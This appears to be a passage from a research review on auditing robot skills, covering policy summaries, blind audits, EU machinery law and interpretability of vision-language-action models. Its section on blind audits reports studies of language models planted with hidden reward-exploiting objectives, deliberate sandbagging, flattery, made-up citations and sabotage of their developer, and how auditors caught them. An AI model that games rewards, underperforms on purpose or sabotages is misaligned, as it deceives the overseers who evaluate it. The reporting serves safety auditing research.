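People can't watch everything an agent does, so they need a selection of clips. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, favours states where the choice of action most affects the agent's expected reward. A state scores 60 if its best action is worth 10 and its worst −50, but close to zero if every action is worth about 10. *I Don't Think So* (2021) cites evidence that these clips help people understand what agents can do.

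HIGHLIGHTS can miss harms that don't affect the reward, which is a serious gap for an audit. If the reward does not depend on whether glasses break, a moment when the robot is about to knock one over may score zero. A policy that copies recordings also usually lacks the estimates of future reward that HIGHLIGHTS needs to score moments.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) compared HIGHLIGHTS with clips drawn at random from the agent's play, using five clips per summary for Pacman. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of states has only about a 10% chance of appearing in five random clips. Summaries that show only the most probable behaviour leave out rare behaviour entirely. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for instance, had people answer questions about a team of agents using either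 charts or an animation of the team's most probable sequence of actions.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also examined how to choose clips, comparing 11 methods in a study where 82 people recruited online judged what agents could and couldn't do. Some methods favoured infrequent states or states where the agent was uncertain about what to do. These seem the most useful for an audit, though they would also turn up many harmless oddities.

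Prediction is a stricter test of understanding. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people studied a summary of 24 steps in a grid world or 12 in an HIV treatment simulator, then predicted the agent's actions in states the summary had left out. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and the drugs so that people couldn't rely on what they already knew. Auditors of a kitchen robot can't disguise a kettle this way, so people who know what it is for may predict sensible behaviour whether or not the rollouts support it.

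A person can also try to match descriptions to behaviour. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), people read or watched a summary, then picked the matching agent from three 20-second videos. One agent pursued its goal, one was short-sighted and one acted at random. These agents are easier to tell apart than two versions of a "move the kettle" skill, one of which occasionally brushes a burner knob.

Studies with robots are smaller or ask narrower questions. For *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), 26 staff and students at Monash University taught a robot and predicted its actions and goals. Most were fairly experienced, with 85% rating their knowledge of robotics at 4 or higher out of 7. In *Show Me What You Can Do* (2021), people watched three simulated robots move and then chose the positions they thought each could reach. This is close to an audit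 because people judged what each robot could do, not whether it had done its job, though reach is much simpler than behaviour.

*SkillComposer* (2026) involved learned skills more directly. Twelve people aged 23 to 67 used ordinary language to program a robot to rearrange objects, prepare a meal and feed someone. The researchers then asked them in interviews whether the learned skills were meaningful. An auditor would also need to know whether the participants understood each skill correctly.

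People's impressions of an explanation are a poor measure of how well they understand it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found that a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how agents coordinated, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suspect that people liked the older summaries because they resembled familiar flowcharts. An auditor should therefore score people's predictions about a skill instead of asking how well they understand it.

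No published study appears to have had people search discovered robot skills for unintended capabilities, although a small one that used different terms would be easy to miss. Nobody yet knows what share of such capabilities a careful human audit would find.

### Blind audits with planted flaws

Researchers can measure this share by planting a flaw and having people look for it without knowing what it is. So far, they have done this mainly with language models.

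In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting faults in how it was scored. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging, but the result covers only one flaw in one model, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

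Automated auditors can take the test repeatedly. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described one that held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or making up citations. An AI auditor questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

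| What the AI auditor could use | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and transcripts from another testing tool | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a second model that wrote varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Generating many different inputs worked best, and tools for inspecting a model's internal activity worked less well. For a robot, the equivalent would be software that generates varied starting states, including ones an auditor wouldn't think of.

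Auditors did slightly worse overall with the transcripts because they relied on them too much. They asked roughly a third as many questions of their own and often followed false leads. They also misread good evidence. For example, one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the transcript summaries described this directly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery. Someone given thousands of robot rollouts could easily make similar mistakes.

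The auditor's success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it found the behaviour in 51.3% of audits with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own.

Unlike their scoring, the scoring in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) penalised false alarms. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one can. A team of three or four auditors received five language models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were honest but had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that each honest one was. They also had to give understandable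 evidence.

After up to 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and labeled all three honest ones as sandbagging. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Retraining on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. Taylor and colleagues say one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few for statistical guarantees.

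Auditors have done better when models did not hide their behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an automated one three models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and two harmless models. The auditors identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither harmless one.

Discovered robot skills are closer to this case, since no one has trained them to hide anything. But a kettle skill can't answer questions about itself the way a language model can. A behaviour that appears in only one starting state out of a thousand is also hard to find, even if it isn't hidden deliberately.

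A robot version of a blind audit would need many skill sets with known flaws. The flaw should be a separate, unwanted skill in some sets, and in others it should appear only from certain starting states or only when skills are run in sequence. The organisers would have to confirm that they could trigger each flaw, because otherwise an auditor's failure to find it would be uninformative. They should also include clean skill sets with harmless oddities, such as an arm that takes a strange route to the light switch.

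Auditors would have a fixed amount of time and would have to report the skill, the starting state and the effect, so that someone else could reproduce the problem. The organisers should count flaws found and false alarms separately. They would also need more than a few tests, because even if auditors found ten out of ten planted flaws, the organisers could say with 95% confidence only that auditors find more than 74% of similar flaws.

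### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy.

The regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A robot that keeps adding to its skills after it is sold would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot that learned its skills in the factory and never changes them.

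The law exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably includes most of the physical robots in skill discovery experiments. It also exempts many household appliances that other EU laws cover, so the law might cover a kitchen robot in a restaurant but not in a home.

For machines that it does cover, the manufacturer must assess the risks before sale. The assessment has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse and any hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. An audit could contribute evidence on several of the more specific requirements:

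| Requirement for self-evolving machines | Evidence an audit could supply |
|---|---|
| The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space" | Logs of where the arm went and what it affected, including runs from unusual starting states and in sequence |
| Software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep it for a year | A check that someone can reconstruct a run from the data |
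| People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Tests in which someone disables a skill and then looks for the same behaviour under other codes |
| Where relevant, the machine must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way operators understand | A comparison between the skill names the robot announces and what it then does |

The movement space is the easier half of the first requirement to enforce, because a manufacturer can limit an arm's reach with hardware that works whatever the policy does. Keeping the arm to its task is harder, because it could turn on a burner without leaving its permitted space.

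Clean test runs can't prove that a machine meets this requirement, because the law sets no acceptable failure rate and even 299 of them don't rule out a failure rate of up to 1%. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. An audit can help show how close that is and which conditions the manufacturer tested.

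EU law requires third-party assessment for only some learned systems. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need this assessment, two of which concern self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. These would include a learned system that stops the arm when a hand comes near, but not a skill for moving kettles, so an independent audit of the robot's ordinary skills may be voluntary.

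The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act applies in full. The European Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting those in the AI Act. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

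## Auditing skills by examining the policy's internal activity

Running a skill shows what it does only in the states that an auditor tries. But the auditor can also record the numbers that the policy's network computes as it turns camera images into actions. Each layer of the network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list it outputs is called its activation. If part of an activation changes whenever the arm is about to reach for a burner knob, an auditor who knows this could look for the change in thousands of recorded states instead of waiting for a rollout in which the knob turns.

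Häon, Stocking and colleagues started this work on vision-language-action models in 2025, with *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They held selected internal units at fixed values, which changed how fast a robot moved and how high it lifted things. The later studies described here all include π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. In π0.5, a vision-language model processes the camera images and the written instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce the next 50 actions.

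### Linear probes

A linear probe estimates one quantity from an activation *x*. It multiplies each number in *x* by a learned weight and adds up the results:

ξ̂ = *w*·*x* + *b*

Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to examples where they know the answer, such as the gripper's height, and then test the probe on examples they held back.

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to four models. They scored the probes with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the position of the robot's hand, probes on the best layer scored between 0.81 and 1.00, depending on the model and dataset. Most of the models receive measurements of the robot's own position as an input, which makes these scores less impressive. Probes for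 the robot's next movement, which an auditor would care about more, scored well below those for its current position.

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but the policy may not use it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) fitted probes that identified the type of instruction, such as a normal request or a request not to do something, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% when given the normal instruction. An auditor who saw only the probes' accuracy might have concluded that the policy could follow instructions not to do something.

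Probes also need labelled examples. To fit a burner probe, someone must already have thought of the burner and found recordings in which the knob turns. Probes are therefore better at checking for known hazards than at finding unknown ones.

### Steering towards a chosen behaviour

Steering means changing an activation while the policy runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues used their probes to calculate the smallest change that would bring an estimate into a chosen range. If the estimate ξ̂ is below the minimum ξₘᵢₙ, they add this to the activation:

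*u* = (ξₘᵢₙ − ξ̂) *w* / |*w*|²

For example, suppose the activation has two numbers, *w* is (3, 4), the estimate is 2 and the minimum is 4.5. Then *u* is 2.5 × (3, 4)/25, or (0.3, 0.4). Adding *u* to the activation raises the estimate by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, to the minimum of 4.5. If the estimate is already in range, the activation doesn't change.

The calculation guarantees the probe's estimate but not the robot's behaviour, so Buurmeijer and colleagues tested π0.5 in rollouts. They ran the bottle task in simulation with 100 starting conditions and the other three tasks on a physical arm with 50 runs per method.

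| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified policy | Asking for it in the instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The unmodified policy chose the fork in nearly half its runs (first column), which shows why audits matter. With steering, it chose the right object in all 50 runs, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. Buurmeijer and colleagues also counted only whether the robot picked up the right object, not whether it finished the blender or oven task.

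An auditor could steer the other way, towards the fork, to find out what the policy can do. But the policy might never produce the resulting behaviour without steering, so the auditor would still need to look for an ordinary starting state that leads to it.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list of features

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need to be told what to look for. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation *h* as a few active features out of many:

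1. It calculates a score for every feature. Grant and colleagues used four or eight times as many features as there are numbers in the activation.
2. It keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. If the scores are 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.9 and *k* is 2, only 3.1 and 2.4 survive.
3. It multiplies each surviving score by that feature's direction, which is a fixed list of numbers, and adds the results to rebuild the activation.

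In symbols, Grant and colleagues' version is:

*z* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*))

*ĥ* = *W*ᵀ*z* + *b*

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the squared error |*h* − *ĥ*|², plus a small term that helps reactivate unused features. The action expert in π0.5 has activations of 1,024 numbers, so an autoencoder eight times as wide has 8,192 features. With *k* = 64, fewer than 1% of them are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as "the gripper is closing".

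The features come without names, so to find one for "open", Grant and colleagues compared each feature's activity in tasks that involve opening something with its activity in other tasks. They divided the difference by the standard deviation and multiplied the result by the share of samples in which the feature was active. A feature with a standardised difference of 2 that is active in 40% of samples scores 0.8. The weighting gives higher scores to features that are active often, which is sensible for describing a policy but bad for finding rare behaviour. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders and found 79 named concepts across five models.

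### A small error can still break the policy

To check whether the features capture what the policy needs, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and let the robot act. Grant and colleagues' autoencoders missed at most 5% of the variation in π0.5's activations (a normalised error of 0.05 or less), but average task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when the reconstructions were used.

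Those autoencoders worked on an average over the 50 planned actions, which removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. When Grant and colleagues gave each of the 50 positions its own features, success was 81.3%. Averaging did severe damage in OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action model, but made almost no difference in SmolVLA, a small one.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, report a more extreme case without any averaging. At one layer of OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, their autoencoders captured 99.9% of the variation, but running the policy on the reconstructions cut success from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each action value from 256 bins, so a small error can change the bin, and the mistakes build up as the robot moves. With the same method, π0.5 kept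 success rates of at least 95% at every layer they tried. An auditor therefore has to test reconstructions in rollouts, because reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether the missing part matters.

The researcher can edit features without this damage by adding to the original activation only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction. Whatever the autoencoder missed then stays in the activation. This is useful for steering, but the policy may be relying on what the autoencoder missed, which isn't in the auditor's list of features.

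### A named feature may not be the cause

Grant and colleagues found features in π0.5 that separated tasks with 100% accuracy. For example, one was active in the two tasks that involved opening something and inactive in the other eight. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if each of 8,192 features had an independent 50% chance of being active in each of the ten tasks, about eight would match any given pattern perfectly by chance.

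Removing the features is a better test. In another set of π0.5 tasks, success stayed at 93% when Grant and colleagues removed features chosen for matching a concept, but fell by 14 percentage points when they removed features chosen for correlating with the robot's movements. Across the five models, removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task.

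If removing a feature doesn't change the robot's behavior, the feature may still be involved, since the network may carry the same information in several features. For example, if an auditor removes a "burner" feature and the robot still turns on the burner, the feature may be mislabeled, or another feature may carry the same information.

### General and memorised features

Some features are active in many recordings, and others in only a few. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, sorted features into general and memorised ones. According to Jin and colleagues, a classifier sorts the features using statistics about when each one is active, and people then name selected features by comparing their activity with video of the robot. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues also used features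 to steer which object a physical robot chose when it had no instruction.

In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) use similar statistics, such as the share of episodes in which a feature appears and how long it stays active. They define memorised features as specific to particular episodes, objects or short pieces of movement. They divide the general features into reactive ones, which reflect the current situation, and predictive ones, which carry information about what will happen next. The clearest predictive features came from models that predict future images before choosing an action.

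Memorised features deserve attention in an audit. If one demonstrator once brushed a burner knob on the way to the light switch, the only trace in the network might be a feature that is active in that one recording. Someone looking for an elegant account of the policy would probably skip that feature. Predictive features could provide an early warning, but only if they become active before the hazard in situations outside the training data.

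### Features tied to events

Naming thousands of features by watching video takes too long, so Jin and colleagues rank them by their connection to events in the robot's movement. Their software first marks points along the hand's path so that straight lines between them match the path to within a set error. It groups similar points using the images, the robot's state and the time in the task. It then scores each feature by how closely its activity around those points resembles a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.

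Jin and colleagues tested whether the ranking identifies features that matter by setting the top features to zero one at a time. They compared the results with those from zeroing features chosen for high activity near the events, for high activity overall, or at random. The percentages are average success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

| | OpenVLA, last layer | π0.5 action expert, first layer |
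|---|---|---|
| No feature removed | 68.0% | 96.4% |
| Feature that changes at events | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| Feature very active near events | 63.8% | 0.0% |
| Feature very active overall | 63.5% | 0.0% |
| Random feature | 68.7% | 95.7% |

In OpenVLA, features that change at events mattered more than features that are only very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from doing anything useful, so it made no difference whether the feature also changed at events. In π0.5's vision-language part, removing a feature never lowered average success by more than three points.

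Jin and colleagues also checked whether removing a feature harmed the tasks it seemed to belong to more than other tasks. Performance dropped by nearly the same amount in both cases, which suggests that the features take part in movements that many tasks share. This makes it less likely that deleting one feature could disable just one skill.

Jin and colleagues' most useful result for an auditor came from amplifying features. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and it still succeeded in all 30 trials. The success rate would not reveal this change, but an extra six centimetres could bring a bowl into contact with a shelf. They had picked this feature at random, so their ranking had not identified it as important.

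The method drops groups of events that occur in fewer than half of a task's rollouts, so it would miss a rare movement. It also looks for events only in the path of the hand, and would therefore miss a glass that slips while the hand moves normally. Jin and colleagues had a vision-language model write descriptions of OpenVLA's events, but they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

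### Features with more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single number, but the position of a hand takes three. The autoencoder may therefore use many features for it, each covering a small region of space, much as a clustering method can split one skill among several codes. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), published in October, gives each feature a small group of numbers instead. The reconstruction becomes:

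*x̂* = Σ *z*_g *D*_g

Here *z*_g is the group of numbers for feature *g*, and *D*_g holds one direction for each number. The top-*k* rule now keeps the *k* groups with the greatest length, which is the square root of the sum of a group's squared values. A feature with values (3, 0, 4) has a length of 5, so it ranks above one with values (4, 1, 1), whose length is about 4.2. The length shows how strongly the feature is present, and the individual values show, for example, where the hand is.

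The researchers compared the two kinds of feature on a physical robot by asking it to put one object in a basket and editing features to redirect it to another object. In 60 trials with each method, the robot completed the redirected task 93.3% of the time with grouped features and 75.0% with ordinary ones. The researchers edited an average of 2.3 grouped features or 2.5 ordinary ones. Each group had three numbers, so the grouped edits changed about seven numbers and were more compact only as a list for a person to read. Ordinary features did better in one test, where edits to image features had to work in new scenes.

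In a second experiment, the researchers traced a behaviour back to the training data. They found a feature in π0.5 that activates when the robot recovers from a failed grasp, then used it to search a large set of recordings of people operating robots. They retrained the model without letting it learn from the actions in the matching stretches, which made up 1.38% of the data.

To test the retrained robot, the researchers closed its gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long it took to reopen. The paper's table gives an average of 12.93 seconds, compared with 3.13 for the original model. Its text gives 14.25 and 1.89 seconds, so the size of the effect is uncertain but large either way. Retraining while ignoring the same amount of randomly chosen data gave 4.34 seconds.

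Without the interference, the retrained robot completed all 20 of its trials, while the original completed 90%. An auditor using a standard success test would have preferred the retrained robot, even though it had become much slower to recover from mistakes. The same search could also help in the opposite direction. If a feature becomes active whenever the robot turns on a burner, an auditor could use it to find the recordings that taught the robot to do so.

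### Replaying one run's activity in another

It is hard to tell whether a feature represents an object or the object's usual location. If the soup can was in roughly the same place in every training recording, a feature that is active while the arm reaches for it could represent either the can or the place. Grant and colleagues tried to separate the two by replacing much more of the activation than a single feature.

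They recorded a policy's activations while it successfully did one task, the source task. They then gave it a different task in a different scene and, at every step *t*, overwrote its activation at chosen layers with the recorded one:

*H*ₜ(new run) ← *H*ₜ(source run)

The rest of the network ran as usual. They reasoned that a policy with a real concept of the task would apply it to the new scene, while one that had stored a path would repeat that path.

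The study covers six policies with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and more than 420,000 rollouts in total. One policy, ACT, takes no instructions. Injection at the chosen point had no effect on ACT, so it provides no evidence either way. With injection, the other five almost always failed the task they had been given, and several moved as they had in the source task.

| Policy | Runs | Override rate, ignoring ties | Success at the requested task |
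|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

### What the override rate counts

The override rate measures how often the robot's movements resemble the source task more than the requested one. It uses the cosine of the angle between two actions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each step, Grant and colleagues calculate:

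Δ = cos(injected action, source action) − cos(injected action, requested action)

If the cosines are 0.8 and 0.3, Δ is 0.5 and the step counts for the source. If they are 0.60 and 0.57, Δ is 0.03, and the step is a tie because Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05. The main override rate excludes ties.

Excluding ties makes almost no difference for π0.5, where only 0.3% of steps were ties, but it matters for X-VLA, where 60.0% were. Suppose 100 steps include 60 ties, 39 steps that resemble the source and one that resembles the requested task. The override rate is then 39/40, or 97.5%, although only 39% of the steps clearly resemble the source. When Grant and colleagues counted every step, the rate fell from 99.8% to 39.5% for X-VLA and from 96.4% to 77.9% for OpenVLA-OFT.

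The rate also depends on what is measured. GR00T's rate was 57.0% in a comparison of the actions the model produced, but 6.7%, ties included, in a comparison of how the robot's hand moved. Ties explain little of that difference because they made up only 5.6% of the steps.

SmolVLA's 52.1% averages the rates for injections into its action expert (78.6%) and its vision-language part (25.6%). The 99.6% for π0.5 comes from the action expert, so 78.6% is the fairer comparison. However, the injection into SmolVLA replaced only part of each layer's output. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way its two parts exchange information, but the weaker injection could explain some of it.

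A high override rate also doesn't mean that the robot repeated the whole path. When Grant and colleagues compared complete paths in 338 π0.5 runs, 87.0% were closer to the source. The figure was 45.8% for the 24 runs on long tasks, but many of these runs ended early, which distorts the comparison. In another test, they shuffled the recorded steps, so the robot was unlikely to be carrying out the original task. The override rate was still 87.0%, compared with 100% when the steps were in the right order.

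### Is it "pick up the soup" or "go to this spot"?

Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activity is a movement program tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. Injecting random activity of the same strength in 200 π0.5 runs produced an override rate of 45.5%, about chance level. This supports part of their conclusion, because it shows that the effect depends on what the recorded activity contains.

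But their main π0.5 test replaced the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, after which the network has almost nothing left to compute. In an appendix, they also reused the random noise from which π0.5 starts each set of actions, and the output matched the recorded action exactly. The experiment is therefore close to replaying recorded movements, and a replay goes to the old position no matter how flexible the policy is. This would also explain why cutting the training data to a tenth made no difference, with an override in all 54 runs at either size.

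The test on a physical arm shows the same problem more clearly. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, a commercial robot arm. When they asked the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl while injecting activity from a block-stacking run, it went to the blocks instead in all 26 runs. With the tasks reversed, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other 8 it reached for the toy but failed to grip it. Without injection, the robot never did the wrong task in 49 runs.

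They then moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position. If nothing was there, the gripper closed on empty air, and if another block was there, the robot picked up that one. When two blocks had swapped places, the robot stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. The abstract describes the gripper releasing at the recorded position, while the appendix describes it closing, but the arm goes to the same place in both accounts.

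Without injection, however, the same policy reached for the object in its new position, so it could still use its cameras to aim. The recorded activity was tied to the object's old position, presumably because π0.5 has already turned "the toy" into a set of movements toward that position by the last layers.

Tests without injection give better evidence that the policy itself depends on familiar positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also changed the object's name in the instruction but kept the scene the same. In three sets of tasks, this made no significant difference to where the hand ended up, although one set had only 60 runs.

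So the label "pick up the soup" may be accurate only while the soup is near its usual place. "Go to this spot and close the gripper" describes the same rollouts equally well. An auditor can easily test between the two descriptions, without access to the network, by moving the soup and leaving a glass in its old place. If the robot picks up the glass, the auditor should change the label.

### From instructed policies to discovered skills

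All the vision-language-action models in these studies learned from demonstrations paired with written instructions, so applying the results to skills discovered without labels is an inference. Probes, autoencoders and injection should still work, since they can be used on the activations of any neural network, but the findings about what the networks contain may not hold.

A policy can sometimes infer its task from the scene without being told what to do. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 31.6% of tasks where the scene made the goal fairly clear, but in only 5.8% of tasks where the same scene allowed several goals. A policy cloned from kitchen segments might likewise ignore its skill code when the scene suggests one chore. If the kettle is the only object within reach, the robot could move it whatever the code, and an auditor who tested only there would give every code the same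 name. Codes therefore need testing in scenes that allow several chores. Skills from free practice are probably less prone to this problem, because DIAYN rewards the robot only when its behaviour reveals the code.

The small amount of data is a practical obstacle. Grant and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500,000 activations, and the October study used about 52 million, but the 400 kitchen recordings contain only roughly 78,000 time steps. An auditor can collect more activations by running the policy, but the rollouts will begin from starting states the auditor chose, and a behaviour that never appears in them may not get a feature either.

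Steering could help with skills that a method has dropped from its list. In scenes with several possible goals, Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to an early layer of the vision-language part. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 for a random direction and 139 for the real instruction. They calculated the direction from runs with the real instruction, and a similar edit failed in OpenVLA-OFT.

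Removing the usual input did not remove the behaviour, at least in π0.5. If an auditor has activations recorded before the makers dropped a skill code, they could add the matching direction to the current network and check whether the old behaviour returns. If it does, the makers have only hidden the skill. If it doesn't, the behaviour may be gone, or the auditor may have edited the wrong layer.

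## Designing discovery so that people can read the skills

Auditors use probes and sparse autoencoders to try to interpret a network after training. Researchers can also design the discovery method so that each skill comes with something people can read, such as the name of the quantity it controls, a list of conditions or a program. These designs usually restrict which skills the robot can discover.

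### Dividing the state into named factors

In most free practice, skill codes have no meaning of their own. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) structures the codes before training by dividing the state of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, into named factors such as position, turning speed, height and tilt. Each factor has its own part of the skill code. An operator who changes the height part should see the robot crouch or stand up, whether or not it is turning.

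Each factor can have its own reward. METRA's reward for distance suits position, because the robot can keep walking. DIAYN's reward for being distinguishable suits quantities with a limited range, such as tilt. The total reward is:

*r* = Σ λᵢ*r*ᵢ + λ_style *r*_style + *r*_reg

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for factor *i*, and the weights λ set how much each factor matters. The style reward favours standing level, moving gently and touching the ground only with the feet. The last term penalises things like excessive torque, regardless of the weights. The policy receives the weights as an input, so an operator can raise the style weight to bring the robot back to a stable stance.

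Cathomen and colleagues trained five policies with the style reward and five without it, then counted how often the wrong body parts made contact.

| Body part | Steps with contact, no style reward | Steps with contact, style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main body | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Shanks | 0.75% | 0.12% |
| Thighs | 4.04% | 0.03% |

The style reward penalises exactly these contacts, so the table shows that the penalty works but provides little evidence about other hazards. An auditor should also test the robot with the style weight near zero, since an operator could choose that setting.

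The symmetry term relies on ANYmal-D having the same shape left to right and front to back. The software adds mirrored copies of every recorded step to the training data and mirrors the skill codes to match. If one code turns the robot left, its mirror image should turn it right at the same rate. Without the mirrored data, turning was often biased towards one side.

This makes the codes easier to read but can suppress useful movements. When Cathomen and colleagues added a factor for each foot's position, the robot did not learn to lift individual feet. With the symmetry term switched off, it learned to lift one foot but not the other three.

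They also compared ways of assigning the rewards. The two middle columns show how widely the skills spread over positions and turning speeds. The last column shows how often a second network that used the skills reached a goal up to 15 metres away.

| Reward | Spread in position | Spread in turning speed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN, no separate factors | 0.39 | 1.07 | 3.4% |
| METRA, no separate factors | 9.83 | 0.21 | 30.0% |
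| DIAYN for both factors | 1.36 | 1.81 | 3.9% |
| METRA for both factors | 8.84 | 0.27 | 9.0% |
| METRA for position, DIAYN for turning | 8.78 | 1.03 | 79.7% |

Only the mixed version has a wide spread in both columns, which navigation requires, though it doesn't have the widest spread in either. A hand-tuned walking controller reached 87.1% of the goals. Both figures varied a lot between runs.

The skills transferred from simulation to a physical ANYmal-D without further training. An operator made it walk while pitching and turn while crouching, but Cathomen and colleagues report no success rates or fall counts for the physical robot.

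They also found that a readable code can stop working. A robot trained with one code per episode tended to keep doing the same thing after an operator changed the code. Changing the code several times per training episode fixed this. An auditor should therefore switch codes mid-run as well as test each one from a fresh start.

An accurate name for a skill, such as "moves the box", can also leave out how the robot does it. Cathomen and colleagues added a 10-kilogram box to the simulation and made its position and orientation a factor. The robot seldom learned to walk over to the box and then push it, and the pushing skills it did learn often relied on forceful collisions.

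### Penalising changes to everything else

A skill that targets one factor can still change others. DUSDi (Hu and colleagues, 2024) discourages each part of the code from carrying information about the other factors. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) points out a gap in this approach. Suppose a robot arm has several skills for moving its gripper, and all of them knock over a cup of coffee. The cup's state then doesn't reveal which skill is running, so DUSDi doesn't penalise the spill.

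Their own method penalises the change itself. Each skill has target variables, and a side effect is a difference in any other variable between the start and the end. The reward becomes:

*r* = Σ *r*ᵢ − ℓ

The sum covers only the target variables, and ℓ grows with changes to the other variables. With the DIAYN reward, 16 equally likely skills and one target, the sum cannot exceed ln 16, or about 2.8 per step. The experiments subtracted 10 for changing a yes-or-no variable, such as whether a cup has fallen. A skill that knocked the cup over would therefore receive a net reward of at most −7.2 at every step until the cup was upright again.

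Colaço Carr and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to collect resources without trampling plants. They trained some agents with a reward that ignored the plants, as a careless designer might. Agents with focused skills still completed the task without destroying any plants, while agents with DUSDi or ordinary skills destroyed plants as they collected the reward. In another world, where the agent had to limit the mud it spread, the focused skills failed when the penalty was set to zero.

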